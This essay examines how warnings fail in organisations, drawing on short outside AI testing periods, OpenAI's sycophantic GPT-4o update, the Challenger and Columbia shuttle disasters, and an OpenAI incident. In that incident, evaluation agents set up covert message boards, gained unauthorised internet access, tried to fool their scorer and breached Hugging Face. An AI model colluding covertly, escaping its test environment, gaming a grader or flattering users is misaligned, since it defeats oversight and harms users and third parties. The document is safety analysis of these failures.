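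| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 working days | NPR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days | METR |

Most of these evaluators had between a few days and three weeks. These periods did not steadily shorten over the two years. The evaluators were doing different jobs, so a longer period does not necessarily mean a more thorough test. Many developers disclose no period, so the table may not be typical of the industry.

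The testing periods are still short by the field's standards. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, describes at least 20 business days as often necessary for substantially novel systems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the same minimum as appropriate for most systemic risks. METR came closest with GPT-5, receiving access four weeks (about 20 business days) before the release and spending three weeks on its evaluation.

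SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra. It narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule but then received only four days, according to NPR. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. He expected the shortage of time to get worse.

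Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time. It had received a first version of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Declining to give an assessment was more honest than giving a hurried one, but it meant that Anthropic released the model on 5 February without that source of evidence.

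Late results also leave less time for repairs. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described evaluation to NPR as part of a cycle in which developers test a model, fix what they find and test it again before deciding whether to release it. A test that ends two days before the launch may give the developer a reason to cancel, but it leaves hardly enough time to fix a fault and check the repair, so d (from the previous section) is small unless the developer postpones the launch.

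Developers can fairly answer that the table covers only outside testers and that their own staff test models for much longer. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that GPT-5.6 had gone through its "most extensive evaluation period yet", which combined human red teaming with large-scale automated testing, though a company has an incentive to sound reassuring in such an announcement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that more time with the finished model would not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

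### The sycophantic update of April 2025

More time alone would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update of April 2025 either, because the people who approved it already had a warning. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published a week after the update, gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

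The fault came from several changes that had each looked like an improvement. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI initially concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

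OpenAI then reviewed the updated model in several ways. In offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before any customer uses it, staff tested skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tracked some kinds of misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, but used those results more to follow overall progress than to stop releases. None of the tests in the launch process measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

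OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version while others keep the old one. The company compares the groups' ratings, preferences and patterns of use. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

The doubts came from expert testers, who talk to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

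OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update because of the testers' subjective impressions alone, when the evaluations and the A/B test were positive. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users. In its post-mortem, OpenAI described this as "the wrong call" and conceded that the testers had noticed something its measurements missed.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A slower staged rollout would have exposed fewer people to the faulty version before it was replaced.

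It is uncertain how much harm the update did. Rolling Stone described people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that such cases had begun before the update, although its author thought the update had made matters much worse. The author also wanted to know how often this happened, which individual stories cannot establish. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025) examined the episode and OpenAI's response, prompted by a later article by the journalist Kashmir Hill about people who had spiralled after asking a chatbot questions.

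It is also unclear whether commercial pressure influenced the decision. No court has yet upheld the California attorney general's claim that OpenAI puts growth ahead of safety, and the claim is too general to show why the company approved this update. The post-mortem attributes the decision to a misreading of the evidence. A company that measures success partly by how much people like and use its product may be especially prone to that mistake, with or without a deadline.

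### When a number should outweigh a worry

In a launch meeting, people can compare a favourable number with the one from the last release. The number also appears to represent many users rather than a few colleagues, and a manager who relied on it can defend the decision later. An impression that something is slightly off is hard to quantify, so nobody knows how much delay it justifies. When the release will go ahead unless someone objects successfully, the person with the impression has to turn it into an argument before the launch date. The engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had some data, but it was incomplete and they failed to stop the launch.

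OpenAI's A/B test measured whether users liked the new version, and users tend to like flattery. A good score was therefore no evidence against sycophancy and may even have been weak evidence of it.

A favourable A/B test and a vague complaint from testers can together make a serious fault much more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of updates make a model seriously sycophantic. Users prefer the new version in 90% of those cases and in 60% of cases where the update is sound, so a favourable A/B result is 1.5 times as likely if the update is sycophantic. Testers say the model seems slightly off before 40% of the sycophantic updates and 10% of the sound ones, so this complaint is four times as likely if the update is sycophantic. If the two pieces of evidence are independent within each group, Bayes' rule raises the odds of a fault from 5:95 to 30:95. That is a probability of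 24%, almost five times the original 5%.

The testers' track record matters just as much. If they say the model seems slightly off before 40% of all updates, good or bad, the probability is only about 7%. Managers without this record tend to rely on how confident the testers sound, which may have little to do with how often they are right.

Test results should sometimes override a tester's concern. If a tester fears that a model has become worse at arithmetic, but it makes fewer mistakes than its predecessor on 10,000 new and representative problems, the concern has been resolved. The same is broadly true if a tester dislikes a model's tone but users prefer it, since the tone is meant for them. A company that let every unexplained dislike override a direct measurement would release very little, and its testers might start keeping minor doubts to themselves.

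A worry deserves more weight when the metrics do not measure the problem it concerns, particularly if the possible harm is serious or hard to reverse. Even then, it is often best to delay the release briefly and find a way to measure the problem. OpenAI could have asked its testers for the conversations that had bothered them, written similar prompts, and compared how often the old and new versions of GPT-4o endorsed a false belief or a reckless plan. If the new version had shown the fault in 5% of suitable conversations, testing 60 would have been enough for about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Users would have kept the old version in the meantime.

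OpenAI said its new rules would require it to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, weighing both measurements and qualitative judgements. It would treat problems in areas such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release. It promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

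Under the new rules, a concern can stop a launch even if nobody has quantified it. The rules do not specify how strong an impression must be, or how many testers must share it, before the company will hold a release. The people approving a model could therefore still properly consider a tester's comment that it felt slightly off and decide to release the update.

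## How repeated anomalies come to be accepted

If a tester says that a model seems slightly off and the release causes no trouble, people will take the same comment less seriously next time. After several such releases, they may expect the oddity and stop discussing it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. By "deviance" she meant a departure from a safety standard, which comes to seem normal when people repeat it and nothing goes wrong.

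### From anomaly to baseline

Vaughan found that NASA's decisions about the shuttle's boosters repeatedly followed the same sequence. A sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged that the risk had increased, engineers studied the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, the flight became evidence for the next review. An anomaly of the same size was now within past experience, and only a bigger one would prompt a serious new analysis.

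Accepting an anomaly can be sound engineering, because complex machines rarely behave exactly as their designers predicted. But the people who accept one need to understand its cause and how bad it can get. They also need a damage limit that they won't raise once it is exceeded.

### The O-ring record

The shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary as backup, sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, reported that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected the gas to touch the rings.

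A 1977 test showed that pressure made the metal parts of a joint move apart, although the design required them to close. An engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol thought the movement would cause no significant problems, and the shuttle began flying in 1981 with the joint largely as it was. Marshall did not formally classify the joint as having no dependable backup until December 1982. The classification meant that one failed seal could destroy the shuttle. NASA then waived its rule requiring a backup, less than a week before the next launch. Many managers continued to assume that the secondary ring would usually work.

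Meanwhile the rings were coming back damaged:

| Flight | What inspectors found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded primary rings in two joints | Accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
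| January 1985 | Gas had blown past primary rings and, for the first time, heated a secondary ring | Accepted the risk, which Thiokol called "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and its secondary ring had eroded too | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

The damage in April 1985 was almost twice what Thiokol had calculated as the maximum. Engineers believed that the ring had been faulty from the start and that a leak test before the flight had missed it, so they raised the test pressure. But they knew that higher pressure blew holes in the putty protecting the rings, which could let hot gas reach the rubber. Damage in the nozzle joints, where this ring had failed, rose from 12% of flights at the original test pressure to 88% at the highest. Marshall accepted more erosion in exchange for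 greater confidence that each ring could seal.

A launch constraint was supposed to stop flights until engineers had solved a problem or shown that it would not recur. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed this one. He could also waive it, and did so for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had long been open. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, requested closure while his colleagues were still looking for a repair. When the commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before the launch. Mulloy said this was a clerical error.

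The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared these decisions to Russian roulette, in which a player who survives one turn faces the same danger on the next. NASA did not know how high the risk was, and each safe flight provided only a little evidence about it. The shuttle had completed 24 flights without a disaster, but if every flight had carried a 2% risk of one, the chance of completing all 24 safely would still have been 62% (0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62).

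### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so a ring might not stay in contact with the metal as the joint opened. In a bench test the previous year, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact and one at 75°F had lost contact for 2.4 seconds. A ring at 50°F had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

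That evening Thiokol and NASA held a teleconference. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described the jet-black soot that gas had left between the rings on the 53°F flight. Others on the call asked him to quantify his concern, and he could not. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

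George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. With a 53°F limit, he said, the shuttle might not fly until April. The two sides were partly weighing different consequences. In an earlier call, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, which would have had little effect on the schedule, but a permanent temperature limit could have disrupted all of it.

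Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson continued to object, and Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided to recommend the launch. They argued that the primary ring could lose three times as much material as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would hold if the primary failed to seal. They conceded that cold was a concern but called the data inconclusive.

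Lund later had difficulty explaining why he had changed his mind. Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its claim that the boosters were ready, but that night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Boisjoly also described this reversal of the burden of proof. Because the evidence was inconclusive, the reversal was enough to let the shuttle fly. The engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, however good their data. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that anyone who had "proved" that the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong about most of them, because five held.

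### The flights missing from the comparison

The engineers had stronger evidence than they realised. During the discussion, people compared the temperatures of flights on which the rings were damaged. For the field joints, which connected the booster's segments and were the type that failed on Challenger, those temperatures were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, with no obvious pattern.

The comparison left out the flights without damage, all of which had taken place at 66°F or above. When the commission put them back, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. (The sea had claimed the boosters from one of those 20, so nobody knows their condition.) If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 recovered flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be

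7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.4%

This slightly overstates the case, because the line between cold and warm was drawn after looking at the results. The leak test might also explain part of the pattern, since all four cold flights came after NASA raised the test pressure for the field joints. But cold seems to have mattered even among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, where all four cold flights had damage, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones.

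In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the 23 earlier flights to estimate the danger at 31°F (−1°C), the joint temperature at Challenger's launch. They put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13% or more, and estimated that waiting for 60°F (16°C) would have reduced it to about 2%. These figures are uncertain because the estimate for 31°F requires what Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call an "enormous extrapolation" from flights at 53°F (12°C) and above. That uncertainty was hardly an argument for launching, since Thiokol's engineers had objected because no shuttle had flown in such cold.

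### Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle in a similar way. Insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003 and struck the left wing. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

The shuttle's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam that could hit the spacecraft. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. NASA came to treat the resulting damage as something to repair between flights. When a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers did not classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, and they let the next mission fly before engineers had finished studying the cause.

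NASA had also promised to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and the Board concluded that this deadline had influenced managers' decisions. A serious foam problem would have threatened the flights leading up to that launch.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to obtain pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers turned down or cancelled the requests because nobody had established a mandatory need. Without pictures, the engineers could hardly show that the damage was dangerous enough to justify the request. The Board observed that they had to prove the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986.

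### Why near misses reassure people

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, partly by luck, did not. It should usually make people more worried. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of designs are dangerous, and that half of all flights with a dangerous design return safely but damaged, compared with one in ten flights with a sound design. By Bayes' rule, a safe but damaged return then raises the probability that the design is dangerous from 5% to about 21%. Someone who notices only the safe return, and not the damage, will wrongly lower the estimate.

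People seem to treat near misses as successes. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure, even though only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

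Further experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. Students ran a simulated rover mission day by day, using estimates of how likely the wheels were to suffer damage, and received payoffs for their decisions. In one version, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data but told only some participants about earlier near misses. Those participants felt less at risk and were more likely to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these participants were sensibly updating a probability, but thought it more likely that the near misses had changed how dangerous the situation felt.

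In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hazards such as hurricanes and a storm approaching an oil rig. They found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur became complacent, whereas those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. Reports of the same flight could therefore lead to different decisions, depending on whether they described a damaged ring that "sealed as expected" or gas that "came within one ring of escaping".

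The participants made hypothetical or simulated choices, with far less at stake than in a real launch. The results are still useful for understanding Challenger, because the participants had no customer to please or schedule to meet, which suggests that near misses can make people take more risk even without commercial pressure.

### Whether anyone knowingly gambled

Vaughan began her research suspecting that NASA's managers had broken rules to stay on schedule, but concluded that they had largely followed the rules. She rejected the "amoral calculator" theory, in which managers deliberately violate a safety rule after weighing the benefits against the risks. In her account, NASA's managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe, because years of formal reviews had found the damage acceptable. The warnings were also hard to interpret. Some were followed by good results, others rested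 on thin evidence, and the rest had become routine through repetition.

Some of the testimony supports her. Boisjoly told the commission that one test result had made him comfortable with continuing to fly in normal conditions. Hardy said the argument on 27 January was typical of many earlier discussions about readiness. He also refused to overrule Thiokol, which suggests he was not determined to launch whatever the danger.

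Other participants described pressure and a deliberate override. Boisjoly inferred from the tone of NASA's comments that Thiokol's managers had been under great pressure to launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after his company had reversed its position. He recalled telling NASA's managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the conditions for which engineers had qualified the motor. Mason, however, said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to his thinking.

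All of them testified after the accident and had reputations to protect, so what they wrote beforehand is better evidence. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Lund in a memo that a failed field joint would cost lives and that the company risked losing a flight if it didn't act immediately. Lund already had this explicit warning when he made the decision as a manager rather than as an engineer. The commission concluded that Thiokol changed its recommendation at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

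Vaughan convincingly explains how O-ring erosion became acceptable between 1981 and 1985, but her account of the half-hour in which Thiokol reversed its recommendation against launching is less satisfying. Mason said the private discussion had drawn attention to a test in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, but that test did not address the cold, and Thiokol had no new measurements. NASA's managers had made clear which answer they wanted, and the engineers now had to prove that launching was unsafe.

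The two accounts conflict less if one separates what Thiokol's managers knew from what they expected. They knew they were overruling their engineers, but nothing in the testimony suggests they expected the crew to die. Years of accepted damage had made the engineers' fears seem exaggerated, and pressure from a customer then gave the managers a reason to set those fears aside.

### The case that AI companies are drifting

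Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same process. They identify four mechanisms, drawing on Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Commercial pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof on to those who urge caution. A record free of disasters gives false assurance. The division of labour stops concerns from reaching decision-makers, a problem known as structural secrecy. Outside overseers lose their independence. They claim that all four mechanisms are already visible at the leading AI companies.

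The evidence that the burden of proof has shifted at AI companies is uneven. Barkett and colleagues cite the mathematical race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race, and a paper on collaboration between laboratories. These sources give reasons to expect such a shift, but a mathematical model cannot show that one has happened. OpenAI says it treats a model as dangerous when it cannot rule the danger out, which is evidence against a shift if the company follows that practice.

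On false assurance, they argue that each generation of models released without catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to defend. They also cite OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which shows that agents can escape their test environment. The incident would support their argument more directly if staff had noticed earlier escapes and come to accept them. As evidence of structural secrecy, they point to safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their employers put products first. The resignations show serious disagreement, but leaders may have heard the researchers' concerns and rejected them.

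The evidence on oversight is firmer, since AI companies largely write, test and enforce their own safety policies. But "erosion" may be the wrong word, because AI companies have never had a regulator comparable to Boeing's, which had decades of authority to lose.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that "consistency is not proof" and that the resignations and policy changes would also fit companies that were learning under difficult conditions. They also note that an engineer can measure the damage to an O-ring, while it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is an anomaly. AI developers talk about these risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, though Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness alone will not prevent the drift.

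One suggested way to distinguish learning from normalization is to track how companies revise their safety policies. A company that is learning would revise them after new safety information, while one that is drifting into normalization would loosen them after competitive events. Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 shows how hard such revisions may be to interpret. The company cited competition, which looks like drift, but it may also have been correcting the perverse incentive that GovAI identified in the old rules.

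The choice of cases creates a more basic problem. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say that these cases cannot show how often the mechanisms end in failure. The cases also cannot show whether the mechanisms are more common in organisations that fail than in those that do not. Suppose that ten of 1,000 organisations running hazardous technologies have disasters, and that all ten are under commercial pressure. If 900 of the other 990 are also under pressure, only about 1% of the organisations under pressure (10 of 910) have a disaster, and a study of the ten would not reveal this.

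The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in every industry examined, including oil and gas, aviation and healthcare. But the review covered studies that had applied the idea of normalization, so it is a poor guide to organisations where the idea did not fit. The teleconference participants made a similar mistake when they compared only the flights with damage. To test the claim about AI companies, researchers would need records of both the anomalies that companies accepted and those they fixed, including the many that never harmed anyone.

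## How warnings fail to reach or move the people who decide

Staff at OpenAI saw AI agents using an unauthorised message board more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Other staff found the board two weeks before the breach. Neither discovery stopped the work, and the leaders who handled security incidents still did not know about the board in early July. The New York Times has reported that two employees did warn executives, months earlier, that OpenAI was not monitoring its tests properly.

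### The Hugging Face timeline

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. The last column shows where each signal was lost among the five steps from signal to action: noticing, interpreting, reporting, deciding and acting. OpenAI does not classify the events this way, and some could fit more than one step.

| Date in 2026 | What appeared | Who saw it | What they decided | Step that failed |
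|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI records no decision | Reporting |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which led back to a hacking evaluation | A monitoring tool, then responders | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop | Deciding |
| 5 July | An outage, and behind it a compromised package server | Monitoring systems, then responders | Took the server offline and repaired it | Interpreting, and therefore acting |
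| 7 July | No new signal | – | Hacking evaluations resumed | Reporting, because leaders did not know about the board |
| 11–13 July | The breach of Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | None | Noticing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public account of an intrusion | OpenAI staff | Asked whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | Interpreting |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity, then stolen Hugging Face credentials | A monitoring tool, then responders | Stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face | None, but the breach had ended a week earlier |

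The board began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking for a file it needed for its task and could not find. By the next day, other agents were finding similar notes. OpenAI does not say how the team that saw the board in late May interpreted it, or whether the team told anyone. The team may have thought the notes were just a curiosity. If so, it misinterpreted the signal before the question of reporting it arose.

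The board was more serious than it looked because it and the unintended internet access were available while OpenAI was training models, including the research prototype that later led the breach. OpenAI later found that some of its models had learned to use improvised channels during training, and that training had then reinforced the habit. The people who saw the board in May may have had no way of knowing this.

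The responders who investigated the alert of 27 June traced the scanning to a particular run of ExploitGym, the hacking test, and found that its agents were using the message board. But the on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was not required. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, and the technical report does not attribute the decision to a deadline.

One plausible explanation is that tracing the alert to a hacking test reassured people. But the trace did not show that the traffic was staying inside the test.

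Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the breach, since the pause in early July did not. Agents had a new message board a day after the tests restarted. Staff had misunderstood the defect, so the pause was unlikely to fix it. A halt in June would have been more useful if someone had used it to ask why agents in separate tests were talking to each other.

The repairs that staff made during the July pause dealt with weaknesses in the software. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, but OpenAI calls this a side effect in a post accompanying the technical report. Staff had not been trying to stop the agents from communicating.

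Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach itself. The company already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but applied it mainly to models its staff used for coding rather than to research runs. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

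That estimate is the company's own, made with hindsight, and it covers only the first of the five steps. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, but people let the run continue. An earlier alert in July would have helped only if whoever received it had decided differently. OpenAI has since adopted rules on when staff should pause an activity after such an alert.

Once staff understood what had happened, they acted quickly. In the first hours of 20 July they disabled 311 file repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the prototype's family of models was shut down, but they later found another version still in light use and stopped it on 29 July.

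### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises. They analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly with the help of AI models, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

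Their findings indicate how much OpenAI's staff had missed. Agents set up a new main message board on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 were using it within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's report mainly describes them as cheating by looking for solutions online, though it also describes attempts to deceive the automatic scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. Wijk and colleagues say the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. The difference affects how a company should respond, because better protection for the answers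 would do little to stop agents that already have them and are trying to fool the scorer.

The investigation provides almost no check on the decisions people made. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the sighting in May. The June alert fell within that period, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The seven agreed questions covered the agents and the test, and the agreement ruled out any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards or of its own investigation. The public account of who at OpenAI knew what therefore comes from OpenAI, although the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

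OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that, while drafting, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

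Commenters on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised the investigation's narrow scope, and one argued that nobody should call the report independent. The objection is strongest for the questions OpenAI excluded. It is weaker for the agents' behaviour, because the investigators worked from raw records and published an explanation of the attack that differs from OpenAI's.

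### How knowledge stays in one part of an organisation

OpenAI said that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response." That statement covers two failures. If leaders did not know that the board existed, other people in the company had information that never reached them. If nobody understood why the board mattered, telling leaders about it might have changed nothing. OpenAI's accompanying post points to the second failure, because it describes the board's wider implications as "not yet understood" without saying who had not understood them.

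The statement also refers to only one group of leaders. OpenAI does not say whether those in charge of research or training knew about the board.

The first failure is an example of what Vaughan called structural secrecy, in which information fails to reach decision-makers even though nobody deliberately hides it. Each specialist sees part of a problem. Managers cannot read everything the specialists produce, so they rely on summaries of decisions, which often leave out the doubts people raised beforehand.

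The Thiokol engineers' objections to launching Challenger never reached the officials who gave the final approval. Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at the Marshall centre, took part in the teleconference where the engineers raised them, and he told Marshall's director about it. He did not tell the officials further up the launch chain because he considered the matter resolved at his level. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

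A warning can also reach managers in a form that hides its importance. While Columbia was in orbit in 2003, engineers prepared a slide for managers about the foam that had struck the shuttle. Its title suggested that the test data gave a cautious estimate of the damage. The bottom of the slide listed the foam's volume as about 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives.

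When evidence is split among teams, each team can reason correctly and still see too little to act. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of a serious defect, and the company would stop work at 20%. Three teams each see a different warning, and each warning is four times as likely if the defect exists as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each team calculates a probability of about 7.5% and carries on. If the warnings are independent and someone combines them, the odds rise from 2:98 to 128:98, a probability of about 57%.

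These figures are invented, and OpenAI's three early signals were not independent, since agents were using the same software in May, June and July. The combined evidence would therefore have been weaker than the example suggests, but still stronger than any one signal. An engineer who knew in July that a team had seen the message board in May would have had good reason to doubt that repairing one server would solve the problem.

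Senior managers would soon stop reading reports if they were sent every oddity, so a company needs someone whose job is to compare signals from different teams, and who knows enough about both security and model training to recognise when those signals are related. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that behaviour like this may not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may require several kinds of specialist.

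### Why people keep concerns to themselves

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, in *Organizational Silence* (2000), proposed an explanation for why whole workforces keep concerns from management. Managers may fear criticism, believe that employees look out mainly for themselves, and assume that management knows best. Such managers tend to centralise decisions and give employees few ways to raise criticism. Employees then come to share the view that speaking up is pointless or dangerous.

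Their paper was theoretical and did not test these claims. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees. Of these, 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason, given by 30%, was fear of being seen negatively, for example as a troublemaker. A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared punishment.

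Forty interviews cannot show how common silence is. The employees had often kept quiet about a colleague's performance or their own pay, and they might have spoken up about a danger to the public. Still, a policy against retaliation addresses only one of the reasons they gave for keeping quiet. It does not help someone who expects managers to ignore the concern or who does not want to be known as difficult.

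Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect". Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser introduced the term in 1970, after experiments in which people were more willing to give a stranger good news than bad news. Information systems researcher Mark Keil and his colleagues looked for the same behaviour in software projects, where managers regularly report progress to executives who cannot easily check it.

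Andrew Snow, Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed 56 software project managers for *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007). They found that the managers biased about 60% of their status reports, and that the bias was roughly twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Executives therefore learn less from such managers' favourable reports than the wording suggests.

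A warning can become weaker as it moves up through management. If a tester tells a team leader that a model has "serious unexplained behaviour", the team leader may write "some open issues" and a director may write "on track, with minor issues". Both have softened the message a little without lying outright. The executive who receives the director's report might then approve a launch that the tester would have stopped.

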